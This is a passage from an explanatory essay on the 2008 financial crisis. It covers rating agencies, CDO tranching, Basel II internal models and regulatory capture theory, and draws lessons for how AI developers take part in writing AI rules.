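# Lessons from the 2008 financial crisis for AI regulation: should the regulated industry help write the rules?

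## What happened in 2008 and what it means for an industry to write its own rules

The financial crisis of 2008 was the worst in the United States since the Great Depression. It followed some thirty years in which US regulators left more and more judgments about risk to banks and to credit rating agencies, private firms such as Moody's that grade how likely a debtor is to repay. Governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and both sides of that debate use the crisis as a precedent. Critics of AI companies cite it as a reason to keep the companies out of the drafting. The companies themselves, and some others, propose copying the bodies through which parts of finance regulate themselves. Which lesson holds depends on what went wrong in 2008 and on what "helping to write the rules" means, since the phrase covers everything from sending a letter to running the regulator.

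### The crisis

In the early 2000s interest rates were low, house prices were rising, and American lenders gave mortgages to people with poor credit or no proof of income. The lenders could be careless because they sold the loans on. Financial firms pooled the mortgages into securities, which are tradable claims on the borrowers' payments, and divided each pool into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Rating agencies gave the top tranches their best grade, AAA. Firms then pooled the hard-to-sell lower tranches and divided them into new tranches. About 80 percent of these also got high ratings, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits.

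Banks financed many of these securities with very little of their own money. By one measure, the five big investment banks had $40 of assets for every $1 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. According to the official inquiry's figures, reprinted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of its assets could wipe out such a firm. Much of the borrowing came due every night.

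House prices peaked in 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent. Borrowers defaulted, and the rating agencies made almost 40,000 downgrades in the first nine months of 2008. Bernanke (2012), then head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called what followed a classic panic, in which short-term lenders lost confidence and pulled their money out. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed within days in March 2008. In September the government took over the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG. According to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, US output fell by 4.3 percent and unemployment reached 10 percent.

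### Six ways to take part in rule-making

A regulated firm can take part in rule-making in at least six ways, which differ in how much of the decision the regulator gives up.

The weakest way for an industry to help write rules is to answer a consultation. US agencies make most of their rules by notice and comment: the agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. A bank has the same formal right to comment as any member of the public. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to free those banks from a range of state laws and received more than 2,700 letters. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that the great majority of the individually written letters opposed the proposal. The agency changed some details but kept the core, so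 the balance of opinion in the letters did not decide the outcome.

A firm can also supply the data. Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, calls it a paradox that regulators need constant, close contact with firms to follow a technical and fast-moving market, while the same contact lets the firms' interests influence regulation. The 2008 crisis showed how far this dependence can go. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that a month before Lehman's collapse the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to learn what exposures the firm had through its derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else. That example concerns supervision, but people drafting rules have the same problem, because the firm knows the numbers and has some say over which ones to hand over and when.

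Companies can also propose legal text for legislators to vote on. In 2013 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to undo part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law made in response to the crisis. Citigroup's lobbyists had offered draft language, and 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). The bill targeted a provision that would have made banks move certain risky derivatives into separate companies without federal deposit insurance (Mother Jones, *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists*, 2013).

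A firm that sits on a standards committee helps make decisions that legislators never see. A law often states a general duty and leaves the technical detail to experts, many of whom work for the firms concerned. Under the European Union's AI Act, company employees sit with academics and others on the committee that drafts technical standards. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirement.

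A firm has even more power when it supplies the measurements used to enforce a rule. Banks must meet a capital requirement, a minimum share of their assets or risks that they have to fund with owners' money. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, let the large investment banks calculate their capital with their own statistical models. In exchange it got new powers to oversee them, which, by Kwak's account, it hardly used. Rating agencies play the same role when a rule relies on their ratings and the seller of the bond pays for them. The FDIC notes that sellers typically shopped around for a favourable rating. In both cases the regulator sets the limit, but someone with a stake in the result determines whether the firm meets it, and continues to do so every day, long after the consultation on the rule has closed.

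Last, the industry can run the regulator. A self-regulatory organization is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US stockbrokers, under the SEC's supervision.

Whether industry should help write the rules therefore depends on which of these steps is involved. Hardly anyone would bar a firm from commenting on a draft, since a regulator that refused to hear from firms would write worse rules. But a bank whose own model sets its capital requirement has a reason to shade every doubtful estimate toward a lower requirement, and outsiders see only the total. The ranking is rough, because an industry-written paragraph that a legislature adopts without much thought can influence the rules more than a seat on a committee with thirty other members.

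### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulation, over time, towards its own interests and away from the public's. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler made the classic argument that this is normal. He held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The article made the phrase "regulatory capture" famous, although Stigler never used it there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

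One of Stigler's examples was oil. The United States limited petroleum imports at the time, which by his figures cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little to make anyone study import policy, let alone organise against it, but the limits were worth a great deal of effort to the oil companies. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that compact groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers, as an article in ProMarket (2021) recounts. Elections do not correct this, in Stigler's account, because voters choose a representative every few years on all issues at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and people who have each saved a few dollars will not be grateful enough to keep that politician in office.

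His evidence did not fully support his conclusion. He looked at American states' limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Limits were tighter where the average rail haul was short and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks. He also studied when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, but admitted that those results were weak. Fifty years later, a critic in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's faults.

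The industries Stigler described wanted regulation because licences and quotas kept out competitors, but the banks in the 2008 crisis mostly wanted less of it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this second pattern corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or get an agency to stop enforcing them. An AI company could in principle want either a licence that small rivals cannot afford or a safety rule that requires nothing, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

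The oldest explanation of how an industry wins over its regulator is money and jobs. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees, or its staff may hope to work for them. Kwak writes that before the crisis the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, seems to have courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax treatment.

Dependence on industry information can influence even honest officials. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who argued that because an agency has to consider every submission it receives during notice and comment, an interest group can overwhelm it with complicated material. An agency without the staff to check what it receives may end up with the industry's view of the problem because it has no other.

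Kwak adds the idea of "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook. People more readily adopt the views of those they identify with, those of higher status and those in their social circle. Kwak describes how staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to a stranger, thinking he was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," said the stranger, who worked for the bank's regulator. Rules against bribes, or limits on regulators taking jobs at banks, would not have stopped him from identifying with the bank.

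Much of the evidence for cultural capture comes from experiments on people who are not regulators. In one experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. It is much harder to establish whether the same effect influences bank rules, because a regulator who agrees with the banks may have heard a good argument. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that there are always several explanations for a regulatory decision.

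### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss wrote partly out of irritation with how freely people alleged capture after the crisis. Someone who makes the charge, they argue, ought to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

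It is not enough to show that the industry had a motive and gained. They compare the case to a murder in which neighbours heard a father and son quarrel a few days before the father's death. The quarrel gives detectives a reason to question the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

This is a strict standard, and the two editors accept that it will miss some real cases. Even their best candidate, the now defunct board that controlled entry to the US airline business, does not clearly pass, because proof that the airlines caused the policy is hard to find. The Citigroup bill shows that the difficulty usually lies in proving the original rule served the public better. The documents record the bank's intent and action, but settling whether the public was better off under the original rule requires an argument about derivatives. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using statutes as the yardstick,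 so that capture means policy that departs from what the legislature intended. That works when an agency bends a law, but not when the industry's own wording is on its way to becoming the law.

Kwak, a critic of the banks, applies the test to financial deregulation before 2008 and finds that most of it does not clearly qualify. Serious people argued at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad result does not prove that a decision was bad when it was made. Some acts are harder to excuse, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision letting the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked sounder than it was.

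Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In the weak form, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. In the strong form, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it outright. So knowing that companies influenced a rule isn't enough to decide what to do about it.

### Frontier developers, and what there is to regulate

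Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A model's abilities develop as it trains on enormous quantities of text and other data, rather than being written line by line by engineers, so the company often finds out what it has built by testing it. Much of what a government might regulate follows from this. It can require pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public gets it. These tests might check whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its testers. A government can also set rules on how a company protects the model from theft, what it must report when something goes wrong, and whether an outside auditor checks any of this.

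The companies hold most of the evidence on these matters. Paech, a scholar of financial law, sees the same gap in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026) as before 2008, when firms knew far more than their regulators. The gap most directly affects how risk is measured. A developer that designs its own safety tests, runs them and reports the results is in much the same position as a bank with its own risk model, whether or not it has been invited to comment on a bill.

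By May 2026, Paech notes, EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk AI systems, some of them until 2028, while the US government had moved towards lighter regulation and overriding state laws. He also thinks AI is a harder case than finance in one respect. After 2008, financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability, whereas governments regulating digital technology disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Until they agree on what the public interest is, claims that AI companies have captured their regulators will be as hard to prove as to refute.

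## Rating agencies before 2008: private opinions written into public rules

Regulators wrote the rules themselves but relied on private rating agencies to judge the risk of bonds. From 1936, American rules used the agencies' ratings to determine which bonds a bank could buy, and later rules used them to determine how much capital the buyer needed. The agencies at first charged investors for ratings. In the early 1970s they began to charge the sellers of the bonds instead, so the firm that needed a good rating chose which agency would provide it.

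### How ratings gained legal force

In 1909 John Moody began selling investors a manual that graded railroad bonds, and by 1924 three other publishers had copied the idea. Investors who thought the grades worthless did not have to buy them. According to the economist Lawrence White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), the grades became binding on banks in 1936, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as determined by "recognized rating manuals." Banks could buy only investment-grade bonds, which today means those rated BBB− or better on the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale. The other federal bank regulators soon adopted similar rules.

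According to White, the arrangement was initiated by the regulators, who wanted banks to hold safe bonds, trusted the agencies and avoided having to grade bonds themselves. Some people apparently objected to giving private firms this authority, and in 1938 the regulators deleted the reference to manuals. But they kept the distinction between investment-grade and speculative bonds, so in practice the agencies' grades still determined which bonds banks could hold.

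The rule created demand for ratings well beyond the banks. In 1945 banks held more than a fifth of all bonds other than US Treasury bonds, so other investors wanted to know which bonds the banks could buy. State insurance regulators wrote ratings into their own rules over the following decades, and federal pension regulators did so after a 1974 law gave them authority over company pension plans.

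In 1975 the SEC decided that stockbrokers holding riskier bonds should have more capital, and it too wanted to use ratings to measure the risk. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, so it created a category, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Bank, insurance and pension regulators adopted the same list. Over the next 25 years the SEC added only four agencies, without publishing criteria or explaining its choices. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the list to the original three.

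A bond's rating mattered more to its seller as the rules became more finely graded. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages. By the Mercatus Center's figures, it needed $1.6 million to hold $100 million of mortgage securities rated AA or better, even if the underlying loans were the same.

Regulators treated ratings as facts, but the agencies insisted that they were opinions, which let them claim the free-speech protection of publishers. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), by the chairman of a Senate subcommittee that investigated the crisis, describes a security sold by the Swiss bank UBS. Moody's and S&P gave its top four tranches AAA ratings in April 2007. Six months later they downgraded it, and it then collapsed. A hedge fund that had bought some of it sued, but the agencies dropped out of the case because the law did not let investors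 sue them even over reckless ratings. The court ordered UBS to set aside $35 million. So a rating could determine whether a pension fund was allowed to own a bond, but the agency owed the fund nothing if the rating was careless.

### Who paid for the grade

White finds that no one has thoroughly explored why the agencies stopped charging investors, but he offers two likely reasons. Fast photocopiers were spreading, so investors could copy a manual instead of buying one. And bond sellers now needed ratings to reach banks and insurers, so they would pay for them. The conflict of interest was obvious from the start. In 1968, when S&P began charging cities and other local governments for rating their bonds, a reporter asked one of its vice presidents whether the fees might create a conflict, and he said they would not.

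A seller could threaten to take its business to another agency, and an agency could threaten to publish an unfavourable rating that nobody had ordered unless the seller paid for a rating.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, which created a good natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the grades that the two agencies gave the same company bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap closed once S&P charged them too. A general improvement in company finances could not explain the change, because Moody's had graded the same bonds throughout. S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.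 The grades rose only on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies that charged sellers then became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those that charged investors. A company may well tell more to an agency it has hired. Both studies found that ratings rose, but they disagree about whether the bonds deserved it. Jiang and colleagues found rises only where the agency stood to earn more, which looks more like favouritism than better information, though a shakier company might also have more private information to share. Charging investors would not have removed the problem either. Preliminary research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit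 Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants skewed ratings towards the position of the investor who was paying, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could catch them.

For the next quarter of a century the conflict did little visible harm. White knows of no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s in which an agency gave in to a seller, and companies thought of the agencies as tough. According to Levin, a journalist in 1995 grouped them with dentists and tax auditors. An agency that rated thousands of companies could risk offending one of them. Mortgage securities changed the business, and by 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating pooled debts, against 32 percent from its traditional work on company bonds. The sellers of these securities were a limited group of Wall Street banks that came back with deal after deal.

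### From risky loans to AAA bonds

By mid-2007, some 37,000 American securities made from pooled debts had the top rating, AAA. Worldwide, about 60 percent of such securities were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how this was possible, using an example small enough to work by hand.

Suppose a bank pools two $1 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a loan in default pays nothing. The bank then sells two $1 claims, or tranches, on the pool. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1), and the junior tranche has a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

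Few investors want a bond that fails one time in five. So the bank combines the junior tranche with one from a second, identical pool and divides the pair into new senior and junior tranches. The new senior tranche fails only if both of the old junior ones fail, which is 19 percent of 19 percent, or 3.6 percent. Out of four loans that each had a 10 percent chance of default, the bank has made two tranches with a 1 percent chance, one with 3.6 percent and one with about 34 percent. These chances still add up to 40 percent, as they did for the four loans, because the bank has removed no risk and has moved most of it into the last tranche.

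All of this assumes that one default tells you nothing about the next. If every loan defaults at the same moment or not at all, pooling achieves nothing:

| Tranche | Fails when | Independent defaults | All loans default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, from two loans | both loans default | 1% | 10% |
| Junior, from two loans | either loan defaults | 19% | 10% |
| New senior, from two junior tranches | both junior tranches fail | 3.6% | 10% |

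Real loans fall in between. If *p* is each loan's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between defaults (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always come together), the chance that both default is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10 percent, a correlation of 0.2 raises the senior tranche's risk from 1 percent to 2.8 percent. A small error in the correlation would make an agency badly misjudge this risk, even if it had judged each loan's chance of default correctly. Agencies had never needed to know the correlation to rate company bonds one at a time.

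Coval and colleagues then simulated a more realistic market with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. In each pool, the top tranche, 88 percent of the total, received an AAA rating, while the middle tranche received only the lowest investment grade. But when the researchers pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them again, the new middle tranche was also rated AAA. They then raised the bonds' default risk from 5 to 10 percent. The original top tranches lost about 0.01 percent of their expected payments, and the new middle tranche lost half of its expected payments.

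Much of the subprime risk went into a kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO) that bankers made by pooling hard-to-sell BBB mortgage tranches a second time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes one banker as saying, "So we created the investor." The rating agencies accepted that if one BBB mortgage security went bad, another had only a small chance of doing so at the same time, even though these securities held similar loans, made in the same few years, and depended on the same house prices.

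Subprime lending on this scale was new, so nobody had much data on how such loans behaved in a downturn. Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. On a conference call in March 2007, an analyst at an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. Fitch answered that the model would break down completely and that the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

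### Shopping for a grade

The agencies gave banks their rating software for free, so a bank selling a CDO could know the likely rating before it asked for one. Griffin and Tang, finance professors who studied the process, report that the sale documents typically made the deal conditional on a specified rating from specified agencies, and that if the bank and an agency could not agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee and try another agency.

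This is ratings shopping, and it does damage even if every agency is honest, because some agencies will be too generous by mistake and the seller will hire one of those. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found suggestive evidence that this happened. CDO tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If sellers were picking the more generous of two independent ratings, tranches that got AAA from both agencies should have been safer. The study's explanation is that the agencies gave up their independence, and that when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency adjusted its own result upward to match. The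 two agencies often disagreed about how likely the loans were to default together, yet they typically gave AAA ratings to tranches of identical size.

One finding concerns early downgrades and the other eventual defaults, and both practices may have gone on at once. The difference between the practices matters for policy because adding a second agency is a reasonable remedy for shopping but may make catering worse.

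*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using the information that one of the three big agencies had used to rate them. To separate the agency's judgment from its model, the paper compares the share of each CDO that the model would have allowed to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

The agency's model agreed well with a simple independent simulation, with a correlation of 0.82, but its correlation with the agency's final decision was only 0.49. The agency adjusted the model's result upward in 84 percent of cases, and on average the adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of CDOs by this measure, the model allowed 42.6 percent and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the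 highest fifth, the model allowed 85.3 percent and the agency added almost nothing.

Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to overrule its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009, the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had been adding useful knowledge.

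The study also found a second departure from the agency's standards. Before April 2007, only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and about nine in ten met only the AA standard. The study estimated that if the agency had followed its own model and standard, it would have rated the average AAA tranche BBB, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less. The study covers only one agency and one kind of security, but it avoids relying on hindsight because it compares the ratings with rules the agency had already set for itself.

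### The 2006 Act

Congress had begun asking about the rating agencies before any of this came out, after they kept the energy company Enron at investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy in late 2001. Legislators wanted to know why the SEC had approved only three agencies and how it chose them. The SEC approved one more in 2003 and another in 2005 but kept its opaque approval procedure.

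The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required the SEC to set up a formal application process with criteria that Congress specified. It also let the SEC gather information from the agencies and gave it some power to oversee them. But it barred the SEC from interfering with the ratings or with how the agencies earned their money. The SEC could not judge rating models, so it could not have told Fitch to consider falling house prices. The law addressed the shortage of competitors, but not the conflict of interest or the quality of the grades that other regulators' rules relied on.

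The Act settled, at the height of the boom, that no public official would check how the agencies measured risk. This bar did not cause the bad ratings, since house prices peaked in the year Congress passed the Act and the agencies had already rated many of the worst securities. It is also unclear whether the SEC would have used a power to judge the models, given that bank regulators had tied capital requirements to the same ratings without spotting the problem.

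More competition may not have helped either. If agencies were matching each other's lenient assumptions, a new agency would have had to be at least as lenient to win business from the banks.

### How wrong the ratings were

Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades in July 2007. By April 2010, according to Levin, they had cut 93 percent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006, and 91 percent of those issued in 2007, to junk (below investment grade). The figure was 97 percent for securities backed by mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month.

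These figures measure rating changes, not losses. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) assembled payment records for the whole market in mortgage securities without a government-linked guarantee. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3 percent on average, and subprime AAA securities had done better than the other AAA securities. They conclude that the misrating of AAA mortgage securities was modest and that the usual story of the crisis needs rewriting.

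"Modest" understates these losses. Levin puts the historical loss rate on AAA investments below 0.05 percent, so these securities lost more than forty times as much as their rating implied. Ospina and Uhlig also accept that the losses were magnitudes larger than an AAA rating should mean. But investors who held on got nearly all their money back, which readers would not guess from the downgrade figures.

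Their data leave out CDOs, but they agree that losses there were large and that the agencies misjudged CDOs much more badly. Merrill Lynch, for example, arranged 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and 27 of them ended up as junk. This split between mortgage securities and CDOs fits the simulation by Coval and colleagues, in which the first round of tranches was fairly sturdy and the second very fragile. CDOs were the smaller market, with Moody's rating $736 billion of them between 2000 and 2007, against $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

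### Incentives, error or regulation

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* blamed the drive for market share, pressure from banks, faulty models, too few staff and the regulations. The relative importance of these causes matters to anyone deciding who should write a rule or do the measuring it depends on.

The internal emails are the best-known evidence for corrupted incentives. One S&P employee complained that a new model could have come out months earlier if the staff had not needed to "massage" the subprime figures "to preserve market share". S&P rebuilt its CDO model in 2005 and then held it back for more than a year, expecting it to force downgrades of existing deals. But emails are easy to select. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC had gone through more than two million and found only a few embarrassing ones. Levin had to correct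 one of the subcommittee's exhibits, in which Merrill Lynch seemed to trade fees for ratings, because a longer version showed Moody's replying that its analysis did not depend on the fee. The statistical evidence is stronger, but the effect that Jiang and colleagues measured, a fifth of a rating category, is far too small to turn BBB into AAA.

One argument that the agencies made an honest mistake is that many others made it too. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that conflicts of interest were no worse for pooled debts than for ordinary bonds, since an agency would want to protect its reputation. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS took some of the largest losses because they had kept large amounts of the top CDO tranches, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had known the ratings were false. But their holdings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the people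 who built the deals earned bonuses on volume, and many expected to leave before the losses came.

Error also cannot explain the adjustments. If nobody foresaw the fall in house prices, every model would have been too optimistic, but an agency would still have had no reason to go beyond its model, mostly in one direction and mostly for the weakest deals. Griffin and Tang's later paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), compared two departments of a single agency. The department that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored old deals, which had different financial incentives. Deals with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded, so the monitoring department had the better estimates.

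White puts more weight on regulation. The 1936 rule and its successors guaranteed the agencies an audience, the SEC's list kept out rivals, and lower capital requirements for highly rated securities gave banks a reason to buy large amounts of them. This explains why so much money went into highly rated securities, though hedge funds and other buyers not bound by the rules also bought CDOs. It explains less well why the ratings were wrong, since by White's own account the same rules and fees had been in place since the 1970s without noticeable scandal.

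The most plausible explanation combines all three. The mathematics made AAA tranches extremely sensitive to assumptions that nobody could check against experience, the fees gave the agencies a reason to choose favorable ones, and the regulations treated the resulting ratings as permission to buy. If so, the agencies did not need to influence how the rules were written, because the rules already let them set the most important input, the rating.

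White proposes taking ratings out of the rules and making each bank justify the safety of its bonds to its supervisor, using whatever advice it trusts. That would end the agencies' legal privilege, but it would also return the judgment to the banks, which had just as much reason as the agencies to find their bonds safe.

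## Banks before 2008: their own models, and derivatives left unregulated

Before the crisis, regulators were already letting the largest banks help determine their own capital requirements. In June 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from thirteen rich countries, agreed on Basel II, which let a big bank calculate its capital requirement from its own estimates of how likely its borrowers were to default. Two months earlier the SEC had agreed to something similar for the five big American investment banks. In 2000 Congress had also exempted most privately traded derivatives from oversight by the regulators who might have set requirements for them.

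### Why the supervisors gave up fixed weights

The 1988 Basel I accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. It used a few fixed weights. Government bonds of rich countries had a weight of zero, while mortgages counted at half their value and company loans at full value, so $100 lent to a solid multinational and $100 lent to a struggling retailer both required $8 of capital.

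Banks soon learned to work around this. A bank could lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest, without holding more capital, or it could turn loans into securities and move them off its books while keeping much of the risk. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), a political scientist's account of how the Committee made its rules, reports that capital in the banking system rose when Basel I took effect but was falling again by the late 1990s. In September 1998 the Committee announced that it would replace the accord. One of its stated aims was to keep total capital in the system from falling.

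The Committee's first draft, in June 1999, relied on rating agencies' grades, with better-rated borrowers getting lower weights. This could not work everywhere, because most companies that borrow from banks have never been rated. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a rating for only 0.1 percent of the companies in their German data. Banks already graded their own borrowers, so there was a reasonable case for using those grades, regardless of who was arguing for it.

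### What the big banks asked for

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for the largest international banks, had been making that case since November 1997, almost a year before the Committee announced its review, arguing that banks' own measurements followed risk more closely than Basel I's arbitrary weights. Supervisors were doubtful at first. Economists at the Bank of England reported "significant hurdles", because outsiders could not easily see how banks arrived at their grades, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were much less advanced than people had assumed. The 1999 draft covered the idea in a few paragraphs.

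The IIF published a technical report in February 2000 defending the models. By the middle of that year, according to Lall, every member of the Committee had been persuaded, and its working group on credit risk began drafting with the IIF's help. The second draft, in January 2001, set out the new method in detail. The Committee published a long supporting paper with it, *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), and gave the public until the end of May to comment. The IIF counted seven areas in which the Committee had already taken its advice.

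Lall attributes the banks' success to timing. The IIF learned of the Committee's plans early through personal connections. Peter Cooke, the Committee's longest-serving chairman, had helped found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was a friend of the IIF's managing director. Small banks learned of the plans only from the 2001 draft, when the Committee had already done a great deal of work on the models. The vice-president of an American association of community banks told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone". When five large developing countries objected at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process.

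The large banks also got favourable terms on the parts of the accord that mattered most in 2008. *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall, 2009) traces the risk weight on securities rated AAA. In 1999 the Committee proposed 20 percent. After several rounds of lobbying by the securitisation industry, the weight ended up at 7 percent for the safest AAA tranches held by banks using the advanced method. That lowered the capital requirement on $100 million of such securities from $1.6 million to $560,000. In 2001 the Committee also dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives, after the dealers' trade association argued that losses on them had been minimal. A former member later told Lall that the Committee had gone too far: "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

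### Was it capture?

Basel II fell short of the Committee's own standard. A survey by US regulators found that the minimum capital requirement for banks using the advanced method would fall by 15.5 percent on average. An international survey in 2006 put the fall at up to 26.7 percent for such banks, while banks on the simpler method would need 1.7 percent more. The Committee had said in advance what the public interest required, so anyone could check whether the final rule departed from it. Such a check is rarely possible in arguments about capture. The industry's effort to influence the rule is also well documented. By Carpenter and Moss's test, Basel II is therefore stronger evidence of capture than most of the deregulation of the period.

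It is still unclear how much of the change the lobbying caused. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the archives of the same negotiation and interviewed participants. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that access did not always bring influence, and that influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. It found that success depended heavily on whether businesses disagreed among themselves. No single condition was enough to give lobbyists influence, and the combination that did was fragile.

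The supervisors did push back. They multiplied the models' results for credit risk by 1.06 to limit the fall in capital, and American regulators, alarmed by their own survey, postponed the accord and limited how quickly any bank's requirement could drop. Lall shows that the banks asked first and the Committee then agreed, but this doesn't establish that the lobbying caused the decision, because the Committee had its own reason to want something better than fixed weights. On internal models, though, the two scholars agree more than they seem to. If disagreement among businesses defeats a lobby, it matters a lot that the small banks, which disagreed, got involved only after the decision.

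*Basel II through the eyes of Rousseau*, a column in the trade magazine Risk, called the consultation process revolutionary because regulators in many countries had never before asked an industry's opinion on a draft. The small banks did comment, but by then the question that concerned them had already been settled.

### The formula

Under Basel II, the Basel Committee wrote the formula for banks' capital requirements, and each bank supplied some of the inputs. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), published by the Committee, sets out the reasoning. A bank expects to lose something on its loans every year and covers that from its income, while its capital covers the larger losses of bad years. The formula therefore estimates the losses in a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand, and subtracts the losses the bank expects.

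For a mortgage, the capital requirement *K*, as a share of the loan, is:

*K* = *LGD* × [ *N*( (*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*) ) − *PD* ]

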